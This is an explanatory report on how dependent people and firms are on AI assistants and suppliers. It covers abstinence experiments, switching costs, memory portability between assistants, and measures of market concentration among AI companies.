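Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, and several researchers used the block to study programmers on GitHub, with conflicting results. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 programmers, comparing those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. Less experienced programmers in Italy became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block, perhaps because ChatGPT's errors had been slowing them down. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), emphasised a brief fall in software releases instead. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the block ended, while more experienced programmers were unaffected.

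Programmers could also easily evade the block by using a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT, and GitHub's own AI coding tool still worked. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people had had time to become dependent on it. The episode therefore provides little evidence about people who have used far better assistants every day for years.

Researchers can also ask people to stop using AI temporarily. In a study by Oh and colleagues, ten participants went without it for four working days. They put off tasks, accepted lower quality and struggled with ordinary web searches. But they also felt they understood their work better, and some found asking a person more helpful. One student said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she did not think she could do it without ChatGPT. Voluntary studies will tend to miss people like her when they are most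 dependent.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest abstinence experiment so far. It randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

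People who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. They also met more people in person. Their working hours, general wellbeing and mood did not change measurably. Some described asking relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

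The two-week group later reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the difference was not significant in the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared. Participants also reported their own loneliness, and they knew which group they were in. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), but correcting for this gave similar results.

At least 214 of the 306 people in the two-week group (70%) stayed off AI for the full period, so they were evidently able to stop using it daily. The findings on loneliness suggest a subtler effect. These people could still have asked a friend or colleague while they were using ChatGPT, but they had been asking less often. That option could still shrink if asking becomes embarrassing, and some of Oh and colleagues' participants already worried that people would look down on them for asking something they could easily look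 up.

### The price of giving up an assistant

Zhao and colleagues paid participants $40 a week to abstain and admitted only people willing to accept that amount. This excluded anyone who would have demanded more, probably including many of the most dependent users. An evaluator could learn more by asking each person for the lowest payment they would accept.

*PRISM-X* (2026) measured how much people would pay for a subscription to an AI assistant. Because people may exaggerate if they think they are bargaining, it used a method from economics that makes it in their interest to answer honestly. Participants stated the most they would pay, and if that was at least as high as a cost price they could not influence, they could subscribe at the cost price.

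The same method works in reverse. Each person names the lowest weekly payment they would accept to give up their assistant, and the researcher then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the amount they named, they receive the offer and must stop using the assistant. Suppose the assistant is worth $30 a week to someone. She does best by naming $30. If she names $50 and the offer is $40, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she names $20 and the offer is $25, she gives up something worth $30 for $25.

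A high price may show that the assistant is valuable rather than that the person depends on it, since people also turn down money to keep their cars and washing machines. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* mentions a study with the same problem, in which young adults in Bogotá sometimes found AI tools more rewarding than money.

An evaluator who knows only the price a person would ask to give up an AI assistant cannot tell how much of it reflects benefit and how much reflects dependence. Suppose two translators each earn $900 a week with an assistant (*W*) and would earn $800 if they lost it now (*N*). Both would ask for about $100 a week to give it up. The first would also have earned $800 if she had never used AI (*C*), so the whole $100 is a benefit of the tool. The second would have earned $880, because she would have kept the regular clients she has since neglected.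 Only $20 of her price is income the assistant has added, and the other $80 is earning power she has lost by relying on it.

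## The cost of leaving an AI supplier

People and firms that cannot do without AI still have an option if they can switch to another supplier. The quality of that option depends on the switching cost, meaning the money, time, data and retraining that the change takes, and customers are locked in when this cost is high.

Suppose a firm pays an AI supplier $100,000 a year and is thinking of moving. Its switching cost might look like this:

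| Part of the cost | What the firm pays for | Hypothetical amount |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory | Exporting stored documents and conversations and loading them into the new system | $10,000 |
| Prompts and integrations | Rewriting and retesting instructions and software tuned to the old model | $40,000 |
| Contract | Money already committed to the old supplier | $25,000 |
| Retraining | Half a day for 50 staff | $10,000 |
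| Trust | Extra checking until staff learn where the new model goes wrong | $15,000 |
| Total | | $100,000 |

Leaving an AI supplier is becoming easier in some ways and harder in others. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that suppliers use different formats for letting a model operate other software, so a connection built for one supplier needs adapting for the next. A shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, reduces this work. But suppliers now offer to store a customer's memories and documents, which makes the data harder to take elsewhere. Switching can therefore become harder even while the price of using a model falls.

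### Loyal customers and trapped customers

Lock-in is hard to measure mainly because customers who stay may be unable to leave or may prefer the product, and a retention rate of 95% could result from either.

An evaluator can learn more from the offers that customers turn down. Suppose the firm could get an equivalent model for 90% less, saving $90,000 a year, and declines for two years. It has given up $180,000, so

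switching cost + value of any difference in quality ≥ $180,000

"Equivalent" here can only mean equal on published tests, because the firm may know something about quality that the tests miss. The $180,000 figure alone does not show how much of it is lock-in. But if the itemised estimate of $100,000 is right, at least $80,000 needs another explanation. The old model may make fewer mistakes on the firm's own work, or nobody at the firm may have looked at the alternatives.

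The calculation also assumes that the firm knew the saving would last two years. If it had expected the price gap to close after six months, switching would have cost $100,000 to save $45,000, and staying would have been sensible.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Closed models still handled most of the traffic; estimates of their share in 2025 range from about 55% to 80%.

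*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites the 80% figure as evidence of switching costs, since the closed models cost about eight times as much ($1.86 against $0.23 per million tokens, the small chunks of text that suppliers bill for). But lock-in seems unlikely on OpenRouter, where customers can change models by editing one line of code. Those who still pay eight times as much are probably getting something the benchmarks don't measure. Demirer and colleagues suggest unmeasured differences in capability, or concerns about privacy, reputation and customer support. Some customers do leave for a lower price. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

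### How customers respond to price

Locked-in customers should react little when their supplier raises its prices. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, found almost no relationship between a model's price and its usage. But expensive models are often better, so this comparison is weak evidence of how customers would react if a given model's price rose.

Demirer and colleagues had a better test, because several companies often host the same open model at different prices. When a host raised its price by 1%, its traffic fell by about 1.1%. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable and could move freely, an overpriced host would lose nearly all of them. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, which may partly explain why customers stay. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, so the estimate partly measures the software's behaviour.

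A supplier that raises its price after customers have adopted its model may be exploiting lock-in. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found two heavily used models whose low launch prices rose after adoption: Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026. Introductory offers also end in competitive markets, so these increases are weak evidence of lock-in. Such changes were rare, and new models were reducing the price of a given level of capability by about 70% a year.

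### Turnover of models and of suppliers

The leading models change quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its traffic. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none of them had been released by February.

A customer who upgrades to a supplier's next model has not left that supplier, though. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell sharply while use of competing models barely changed. An indicator based on changes of model would have counted many switches, although most of these customers apparently stayed with Anthropic. The leading supplier also changed during 2025, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each in first place at some point.

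Zhang and colleagues used archived web pages to reconstruct OpenRouter's weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026. The typical top model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely the researchers assumed they competed with the old one.

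A model can lose most of its market share without losing any customers, so these figures don't by themselves show that many customers left. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical top model's first year. A model that earned $100 in a $1,000 market, and then $92 in a $12,500 market, would lose 93% of its share but only 8% of its revenue. Zhang and colleagues found that revenue typically fell by 8% among top models still on sale after a year. Much of the lost share may therefore be new business that went to newer models.

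To see whether existing customers were also changing models, Zhang and colleagues measured traffic within 277 applications that buy from OpenRouter. A top model's share of an application's traffic fell by about 5% a week, compared with 7% a week across the platform, so applications were replacing old models. But a growing application can change its mix of models without dropping a supplier. A direct measure would follow each account and record when it stopped buying from a supplier it had used regularly.

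Even on OpenRouter, customers take time to switch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when the available models change, customers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual response. They have to test a new model on their own work and adjust their software. This cost matters less to large buyers. If testing costs $5,000 and the new model halves the bill, a firm spending $20,000 a month recovers the cost in two weeks, while one spending $100 a month needs more than eight years.

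The speed also depends on what people use the models for. A top model's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play, but did not fall at all in translation. Zhang and colleagues found that differences in how much customers valued extra capability predicted most of the variation between uses, although role-play users might also be attached to a familiar character. Customers who keep an old model because it is good enough are not locked in.

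### Why OpenRouter's customers can leave

OpenRouter's customers are probably among the AI buyers most able to switch suppliers. They pay as they go, their software already works with many suppliers, and many of them chose the service because they wanted to be able to switch. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI traffic.

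The OpenRouter data show how customers behave when leaving is easy. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have tested and approved a model for internal use to move more slowly. Comparing the two groups would be a good way to estimate lock-in. If a cheaper and better model won 40% of OpenRouter customers within three months but only 5% of companies on annual contracts, the 35-point gap would be a rough estimate of the share held back by contracts and integrations. The two groups would need to be similar in size and in the work they do, or the gap might reflect different needs.

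### Using several suppliers at once

Multi-homing, or using competing suppliers at the same time, should make leaving easier because the customer already has another supplier. Demirer and colleagues found that among business customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the share using only one model fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to just above 50% in mid-2025. Most firms that used several models still did more than 90% of their work on one of them, which the researchers interpret as experimentation.

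Most of the popular models on Azure at that time came from OpenAI, so a firm using two models there often had only one supplier. In Borri and colleagues' account-level data from OpenRouter, 70% of accounts used at least two suppliers. Fradkin also found a mix of models in four popular coding and chat applications. But an application may offer several models while each of its users sticks to one.

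Sending a small share of work to a second supplier can be valuable. A firm that sends 5% of its requests to a rival has already signed the contract, passed the security review and made the software work. But the percentage doesn't show whether the rival could take the other 95%. Asking how long the firm would need to move half its work, and trying that move for a week, would be more informative.

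### Consumers and what their assistants remember

Consumers who follow AI closely seem to move freely between AI platforms. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of AI users, recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit. Of 170 people who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two AI platforms in the past six months and 53% had used at least three. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT.

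In the same survey, 69 paying ChatGPT users said what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor, and 14% would stop using AI tools. If they did as they said, those who kept their plan would bring in 54% of the old revenue (0.435 × 1.25), and OpenAI would lose money on the increase even after adding what people on cheaper plans paid. But people who say in a survey that they would leave often stay when the price actually rises.

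A user who switches AI assistants moves to one that has no information about them, while the old one may have stored notes for years. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are "negligible" because anyone can open another browser tab, but they did not measure those costs. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, obtained the ChatGPT records of 80 volunteers and found 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which ChatGPT had created without a visible request from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95%, among 7,051 memory updates.

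Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save". They may have missed requests phrased differently, so the true share of unprompted memories could be somewhat lower. Unprompted memories make switching harder because people may not know what is in them. They can't easily recreate these memories for a new assistant or notice if some are missing.

In 2026, both Anthropic and Google offered tools for moving memories from a competitor's assistant. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in March that Anthropic's import feature "is a prompt" (Willison 2026). The user asks the old assistant to write out everything it remembers, then pastes the answer into Claude. Gemini imports memories the same way and can also import past chats. The table draws on Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* and Google's *Import from other AI platforms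 to Gemini Apps* (as of April 2026).

| | Moving to Claude | Moving to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Memories | Pasted text; Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work | Pasted text |
| Past chats | Not part of the memory import | Files exported from ChatGPT or Claude, up to 5 GB each |
| Work accounts | Included | Excluded |
| Places excluded | None listed | European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |

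These tools make leaving easier, but they transfer only what the old assistant includes in its answer. Anthropic also warns that the feature is experimental and that Claude may fail to take in some memories. Google excluded most of Europe, even though European data protection law already gives people the right to a copy of their data. People there can export their chats from ChatGPT but, as of April, could not use Google's tool to load them into Gemini.

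An AI system's stored memories may work less well with a different model, even if they are transferred intact. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have no shared format for memories, according to *Memory Canonicalization* (2026). *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes conflicting earlier results. One team found that sharing memories between different models reduced performance, while another found only small differences when it gave stored memories to two smaller models.

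### Exit fees and the cost of starting again

Regulators have paid most attention to the fees that cloud companies charge customers for taking their data out. The EU's Data Act bans charges for switching cloud provider from 12 January 2027. In the UK, a Competition and Markets Authority investigation that finished in July 2025 found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider each year, and that exit fees and technical barriers discouraged switching. A low switching rate alone doesn't show whether customers stay because of fees, technical barriers or satisfaction with the service.

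Exit fees are probably a minor part of the switching cost for most uses of language models, because text takes up little space. At a hypothetical 10 cents a gigabyte, exporting the largest chat file that Gemini accepts would cost 50 cents. A hospital would pay $10,000 to export 100,000 gigabytes of scans, which might matter, though retesting its software on a new system could easily cost more.

Moving a long conversation adds another charge, because the new supplier's model has to process the whole history before it can continue. The old supplier can reuse a processed version stored in a cache. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on a laptop. A history of 65,536 tokens took 48 seconds to process from scratch and 0.2 seconds from the cache, and processing it from scratch cost 237 times as much. Suppliers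 need not pass this whole difference on to customers, but if they pass on enough of it, a customer's first charge after moving will be higher than it would have been at the old supplier, even if the new supplier's list prices are lower.

Suppose continuing a conversation costs one cent at the old supplier and 20 cents at the new one, because the new supplier has not cached it. One person would never notice the difference, but a company moving a million open conversations would pay $200,000 instead of $10,000. The company could avoid most of the extra cost by finishing old conversations with the old supplier and sending only new ones to the new supplier. A ban on exit fees would not remove the extra charge, which partly reflects real computing costs.

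### When a supplier retires a model

Suppliers regularly withdraw old models, which forces customers still using them to move. These retirements, like outages, are therefore useful natural experiments.

Zhang and colleagues examined 141 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral and found that suppliers typically kept a version running for 16 months. By the time the final retirement notice came, usually about 11 months after release, the typical version had only 2.5% of its peak share of revenue on OpenRouter, so most business had moved before it had to. Some of the remaining customers probably have software that is expensive to change, some like the old model, and some have not been paying attention. Because these customers are unusual, their experience is evidence about the hardest cases but not about the average customer.

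Some forced moves between models are hard to detect. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that xAI retired the model names Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast on 15 May 2026 and now silently redirects requests for them. A customer's software would keep running but might behave differently. An evaluator who counted error messages would conclude that the change had not affected the customer, so it is better to compare the quality of the work before and after the redirect.

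When a supplier retires a model, it usually pushes customers to its next one, so a retirement doesn't directly test whether they could leave the supplier. But they have to retest their software anyway, so trying a competitor takes less extra work than usual. Suppose 2% of a supplier's customers normally leave each month, and 12% of those using a retired model leave in the month it disappears. If customers on the supplier's other models still leave at 2%, the work of retesting was probably holding back many of the additional 10%. If almost nobody leaves even then, customers either prefer the supplier or face other obstacles, such as a contract.

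### Timing a move

The most direct way to measure a switching cost is to switch and time it. For a personal assistant, an evaluator could write 50 questions that depend on what the assistant has learned about its user. Suppose the old assistant answers 46 correctly, and the new one answers 3 before importing the old one's memories and 38 afterwards. The import has recovered 35 of the 43 missing answers, or 81%. The evaluator should also record how long the import took the user, and repeat the questions after the new assistant's next upgrade. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* warns that accuracy on the first day does not show whether stored memories will survive a later change of model.

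A firm could estimate the technical part of its switching cost by running 200 recent pieces of work through a second supplier's model. Staff would grade the results without knowing which model produced them, and the firm would fix its prompts and software until the quality matched. If this took 30 working days at $800 a day, the technical cost would be $24,000. Blind grading would also help to separate lock-in from preference, because it would show whether the old model was better at the firm's tasks. If the same test a year later took 60 days, with similar work and the same quality target, switching would have become harder even though the firm's bill and supplier had not changed.

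## Market concentration among AI suppliers

A customer who is able to leave an AI supplier still needs another supplier to switch to. Market concentration, the extent to which a few suppliers make most of the sales, is the usual measure of how many alternatives customers have. Competition authorities have used it for decades, mainly to judge mergers, so the methods are well established, but the data on AI suppliers are much weaker.

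### How the measures work

The simplest measure is the four-firm share, the combined market share of the four largest suppliers. It doesn't reflect how that share is divided among them. It is 88% whether all four have 22% each or one has 85% and the other three have 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes these cases. It is the sum of every supplier's squared percentage share:

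HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

Squaring market shares gives the largest suppliers most of the weight. The four suppliers with 22% each contribute 1,936 points in total, while the lopsided group contributes 7,228. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score.

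Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) provide figures to try this on in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. They estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

A Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 2,770 is equivalent to about 3.6 equal firms. Smaller suppliers shared the remaining 12%. Even if one supplier had all of it, the HHI would rise by only 144 points to 2,914, or 3.4 equal firms, so the result hardly depends on how the smaller suppliers divide their share.

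Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, based its estimates on a survey of 495 US decision-makers rather than on sales records. It asked them what share of their AI work used each model, weighted the answers by business size, and compared the results with published financial figures where it could.

The trend in concentration is less clear than its level. In 2023, OpenAI had 50% of the market, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives 2,693 points before counting other suppliers. Those suppliers had the remaining 31%. If four equal suppliers shared that 31%, concentration fell between 2023 and 2025. If thirteen or more equal suppliers did, it rose. The three companies' combined share grew from 69% to 88%, but the share held by the largest supplier shrank, and OpenAI was no longer the largest.

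The figures can also change quickly. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) gave Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% and Meta 9%, for an HHI of 2,130 before counting smaller suppliers. The HHI from the later report is about 30% higher, but some of the increase may come from the change of measure, because the mid-year shares are of usage and the later ones are of spending.

### Spending, tokens and numbers of customers

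Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, found a different leader at almost the same time. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 of the world's largest companies and put the spending share of OpenAI, in which the firm invests, at about 56%. That share alone adds 3,136 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so there were at most 3.2 effective firms.

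Each firm found that a company it had invested in was ahead. This does not prove bias, because the two firms surveyed different customers. Andreessen Horowitz left startups out of its survey, including those that make AI coding tools, and coding is where Anthropic is strongest. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the coding market and OpenAI 21%. Those two shares alone bring the HHI to 3,357, so the market is more concentrated for a programmer choosing a model than for customers overall.

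The choice of data can also reverse the trend. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculated that the HHI for language model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while the combined share of the four largest firms fell from about 95% to 81%. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. Du had no data on suppliers' sales and estimated market shares from proxies.

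Borri and colleagues had records of purchases on the marketplace OpenRouter from January 2024 to April 2026. Use became less concentrated among the companies that make the models, with the HHI falling by 11% measured in requests and by 26% measured in tokens. But the HHI for spending rose by 72%, from 1,996 to 3,436, largely because closed models' share of spending rose from 52% to 85%.

Both results are correct. Shares of tokens show how much each company's models are used, while shares of dollars show which companies have the income to build the next generation of models. The January 2024 baseline is weak for both measures, because OpenRouter handled only 11.4 billion tokens in the first week of the data, compared with 15.6 trillion in the last.

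| Source | What it counts | Date | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Estimated spending by US companies | Late 2025 | 2,770 to 2,914 | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Spending by 100 very large companies | January 2026 | At least 3,136 | At most 3.2 |
| Du | Proxies for market share | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Borri and colleagues | Requests on OpenRouter | April 2026 | 1,565 | 6.4 |
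| Borri and colleagues | Tokens on OpenRouter | April 2026 | 1,117 | 9.0 |
| Borri and colleagues | Dollars on OpenRouter | April 2026 | 3,436 | 2.9 |

Newer figures exist, but they count customers. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks payments by more than 85,000 US businesses. Its index counts a business as using AI in a given month if it paid for any AI product that month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a "market share" of 41% in Ramp's May data, against 39% for OpenAI.

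Squaring these percentages would not give a valid HHI, because one business can pay both suppliers. Ramp found that 55.9% of businesses paid for AI in September. If the figure was similar in May, at least 24% of businesses must have been paying both Anthropic and OpenAI (41 + 39 − 56). If every business paid the same two suppliers, each supplier would have 100% and the squares would sum to 20,000, twice the maximum possible HHI.

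Counting customers also gives a small office the same weight as a company that spends millions. According to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), the top 1% of companies spent more than 600 times as much per employee in July as the typical company. A supplier popular with those few companies could lead by revenue but trail by number of customers. Customer counts are still useful for seeing which suppliers are gaining. In August, Kitson reported in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) that Ramp's data showed a shift back towards OpenAI.

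### What the merger thresholds mean

The 2010 US merger guidelines classed a market as moderately concentrated if its HHI was between 1,500 and 2,500, and as highly concentrated above that. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for high concentration to 1,800. Du used the 2010 thresholds and so classed the market as moderately concentrated based on its 2026 score of 2,086, which counts as highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines.

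The choice of guidelines matters for Du's conclusion that the market is correcting itself and that competition authorities can feel less urgency. If the proxies are good, the HHI has fallen whichever guidelines are used, but the market has left the "highly concentrated" category only under the older ones.

Neither line marks a point at which customers start to lose options. The authorities designed them to decide which mergers need attention, together with a second test of how much the merger would raise the HHI. When suppliers with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by

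(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

The 2023 guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. In a market that concentrated, a merger between suppliers with 7% and 8% of the market would meet this test, since it adds 112 points. A merger between Anthropic and Google would add 1,680 points, based on their market shares from late 2025.

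The same formula is useful when a dataset lists one company's products separately. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an HHI of 2,020 among families of open-weight models, based on requests through one Chinese service in late 2025. But the two largest families, with 32.0% and 25.3% of requests, both came from DeepSeek. Combining them adds about 1,620 points, so the HHI among makers was at least 3,640.

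### Chips, cloud services and capital

AI companies have their own suppliers of chips, computing power, data and capital. A customer may be able to choose among several AI companies that all rely on the same chip manufacturer.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from over 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases, dated from November 2022 to October 2026. The resulting dataset covers about 9,700 organisations. They measured concentration by calculating each company's share of the established relationships between companies.

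The paper also reports an overall Gini coefficient of 0.835 for 3,677 companies. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when every company has the same share, to 1, when one company has everything. The table converts the paper's HHI figures to the usual scale.

| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Gini | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 0.835 | 200 | 51 |
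| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 540 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 360 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 260 | 38 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 120 | 83 |

The Gini figures look alarming, but the HHI figures would be low for any ordinary market. The measures differ because the Gini coefficient is very sensitive to the number of tiny companies. For example, three equal suppliers have a Gini of 0 and an HHI of 3,333. If 97 tiny suppliers enter and take 1% of the market between them, customers lose nothing and may gain a little. But the Gini rises to 0.96, while the HHI falls only to 3,267.

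Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, measured how concentrated the ownership of a cryptocurrency token was. The HHI ranged from 109 to 2,336 depending on defensible choices, such as whether to combine addresses belonging to the same owner, while the Gini coefficient changed by less than 0.003.

This difference also affects whether concentration in the supply chain appears to be rising. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is, from upward trends in the Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% of companies. But they report that the effective number of firms has also trended upwards, which means that the HHI has fallen. The most likely explanation is that many small companies have joined the network, making it more unequal without giving the largest companies a bigger share.

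A more basic problem is that Cen and colleagues count relationships rather than sales. Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic counts as one relationship in the month it was reported, and so does a small investment in a startup. They expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. Coverage is also uneven, because they started their searches from 36 AI companies, mostly makers of large models, and could find only publicly disclosed deals.

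Counting relationships can also miss the companies that matter most. TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and other designers, is not among the 15 best-connected organisations in the data. It has relatively few direct customers, but many AI companies depend on those customers. When Cen and colleagues instead ranked well-connected suppliers by how far upstream they were, TSMC came first.

Suppose three equal AI companies rent computing power from three equal cloud companies, all of which use chips from a single factory. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 3,333 among the AI companies, 3,333 among the cloud companies and 10,000 in chip manufacturing. If one AI company fails, its customers can switch to the other two. But if the factory stops, the chips already installed will keep working and none of the AI companies can expand, so customers would probably face shortages and higher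 prices at all three.

The HHI treats every supplier as independent, so it does not capture links created by investment. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, sells computing power and distributes other companies' models. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and uses its models in many products. A minority stake does not necessarily give the investor control over prices or access, so it would be wrong to automatically count each pair as one supplier. An evaluator could calculate the HHI with each pair separate and again with each pair combined, and report both figures.

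### When concentration reduces options

A concentrated market can offer a buyer more usable options than a fragmented one. Suppose a hospital needs a model that makes few errors on medical records, keeps the data in the country and costs less than $200,000 a year. One market has three suppliers with equal shares, all of which qualify, and an HHI of 3,333. Another has ten suppliers with equal shares, only one of which qualifies, and an HHI of 1,000.

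It is better to measure concentration by counting the suppliers that meet a particular customer's needs. A hobbyist might be able to use almost any model, while a defence contractor might have only two to choose from. Fradkin points out that a supplier can attract plenty of customers without having the most capable model, because models differ in kind as well as in overall quality.

Markets with the same supplier shares can also differ in how much each customer depends on one supplier. If three suppliers have 40%, 30% and 30% of sales, the HHI is 3,400. Every customer might buy from all three in those proportions, or each might buy from only one. If the largest supplier shuts down, customers in the first case lose 40% of their service and already have accounts with the other two. In the second case, 40% of customers lose all of their service.

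Large companies seem to be closer to the first case. Wang and colleagues found that 81% were testing or using models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. But a company that is only testing a model may not be ready to rely on it, and smaller firms may test or use fewer families.

Concentration can still do harm. If a supplier with 40% of the market shuts down, the others have to grow by two thirds to replace it (40 ÷ 60), compared with only 11% if one of ten equal suppliers shuts down. Fradkin notes that limits on computing capacity may matter in this market, so customers might find that the remaining suppliers are good but have no spare capacity. A customer with three qualified suppliers also has little choice if all three adopt the same terms, or if their models give the same answers.

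### Entry and turnover

Even a supplier with a large market share has to treat customers well if rivals could quickly win them over. Economists call such a market contestable. The HHI does not measure contestability, so an evaluator also needs evidence about entry, turnover and prices.

Leading models lose their lead much faster than the companies that make them. Borri and colleagues found that, on average, only 35% of the ten highest-revenue models on OpenRouter were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% for makers. Concentration among individual models, measured in dollars, barely changed between 2024 and 2026, while concentration among makers rose sharply. The rapid turnover of models described in the previous section is therefore weak evidence that new companies can break into the market.

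New companies have successfully entered the cheaper end of the market. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that concentration in the use of open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, fell steeply from early 2024. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled about 48% of tokens in April 2026 but earned 15% of revenue, because customers were paying about five times as much per token for closed models.

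Established companies have also overtaken each other. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share of corporate spending rose from 12% to 40% in two years and that Google's tripled. These changes involved little switching, because companies mostly added suppliers rather than replacing them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of corporate teams changed supplier in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already had.

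Much of the competition was therefore for new spending. Corporate spending on generative AI more than tripled in 2025, from $11.5 billion to $37 billion, so a newcomer could become large without taking business from an existing supplier. If growth slows, newcomers will have to persuade customers to switch, and switching costs will matter more. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65% in October 2026. At that rate, spending would grow by about 22% in a year. One month is too short to establish a trend, but a long slowdown would make the market harder to enter even if the HHI stayed the same.

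### Falling prices

AI prices have fallen a great deal. Du estimates that the price of cheap models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.5 years. Borri and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token on OpenRouter fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026, even though many were moving to better models.

Falling prices are good for customers, but they do not prove that suppliers are competing hard, because a monopolist also lowers its price when its costs fall. Suppose nobody would pay more than $12 for a service and demand falls steadily as the price rises. A monopolist earns the most by charging halfway between its cost and $12, so if its cost falls from $8 to $2, it will cut its price from $10 to $7. Competing suppliers would charge close to their cost, so their price would fall from about $8 to about $2. Because the price falls in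 both cases, an evaluator would need to know the suppliers' costs to tell the two apart, and AI companies rarely publish them.

Price cuts that follow a rival's arrival are more informative. Du finds that prices fell faster after May 2024, the month when DeepSeek released a very cheap model and OpenAI released a cheaper one. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for a reasoning model, while OpenAI charged $15 for its own. This gap does not prove that OpenAI had market power, as Du argues it does, because DeepSeek may have had lower costs or accepted a loss. Even Du attributes most of the fall in prices to more efficient software and model designs.

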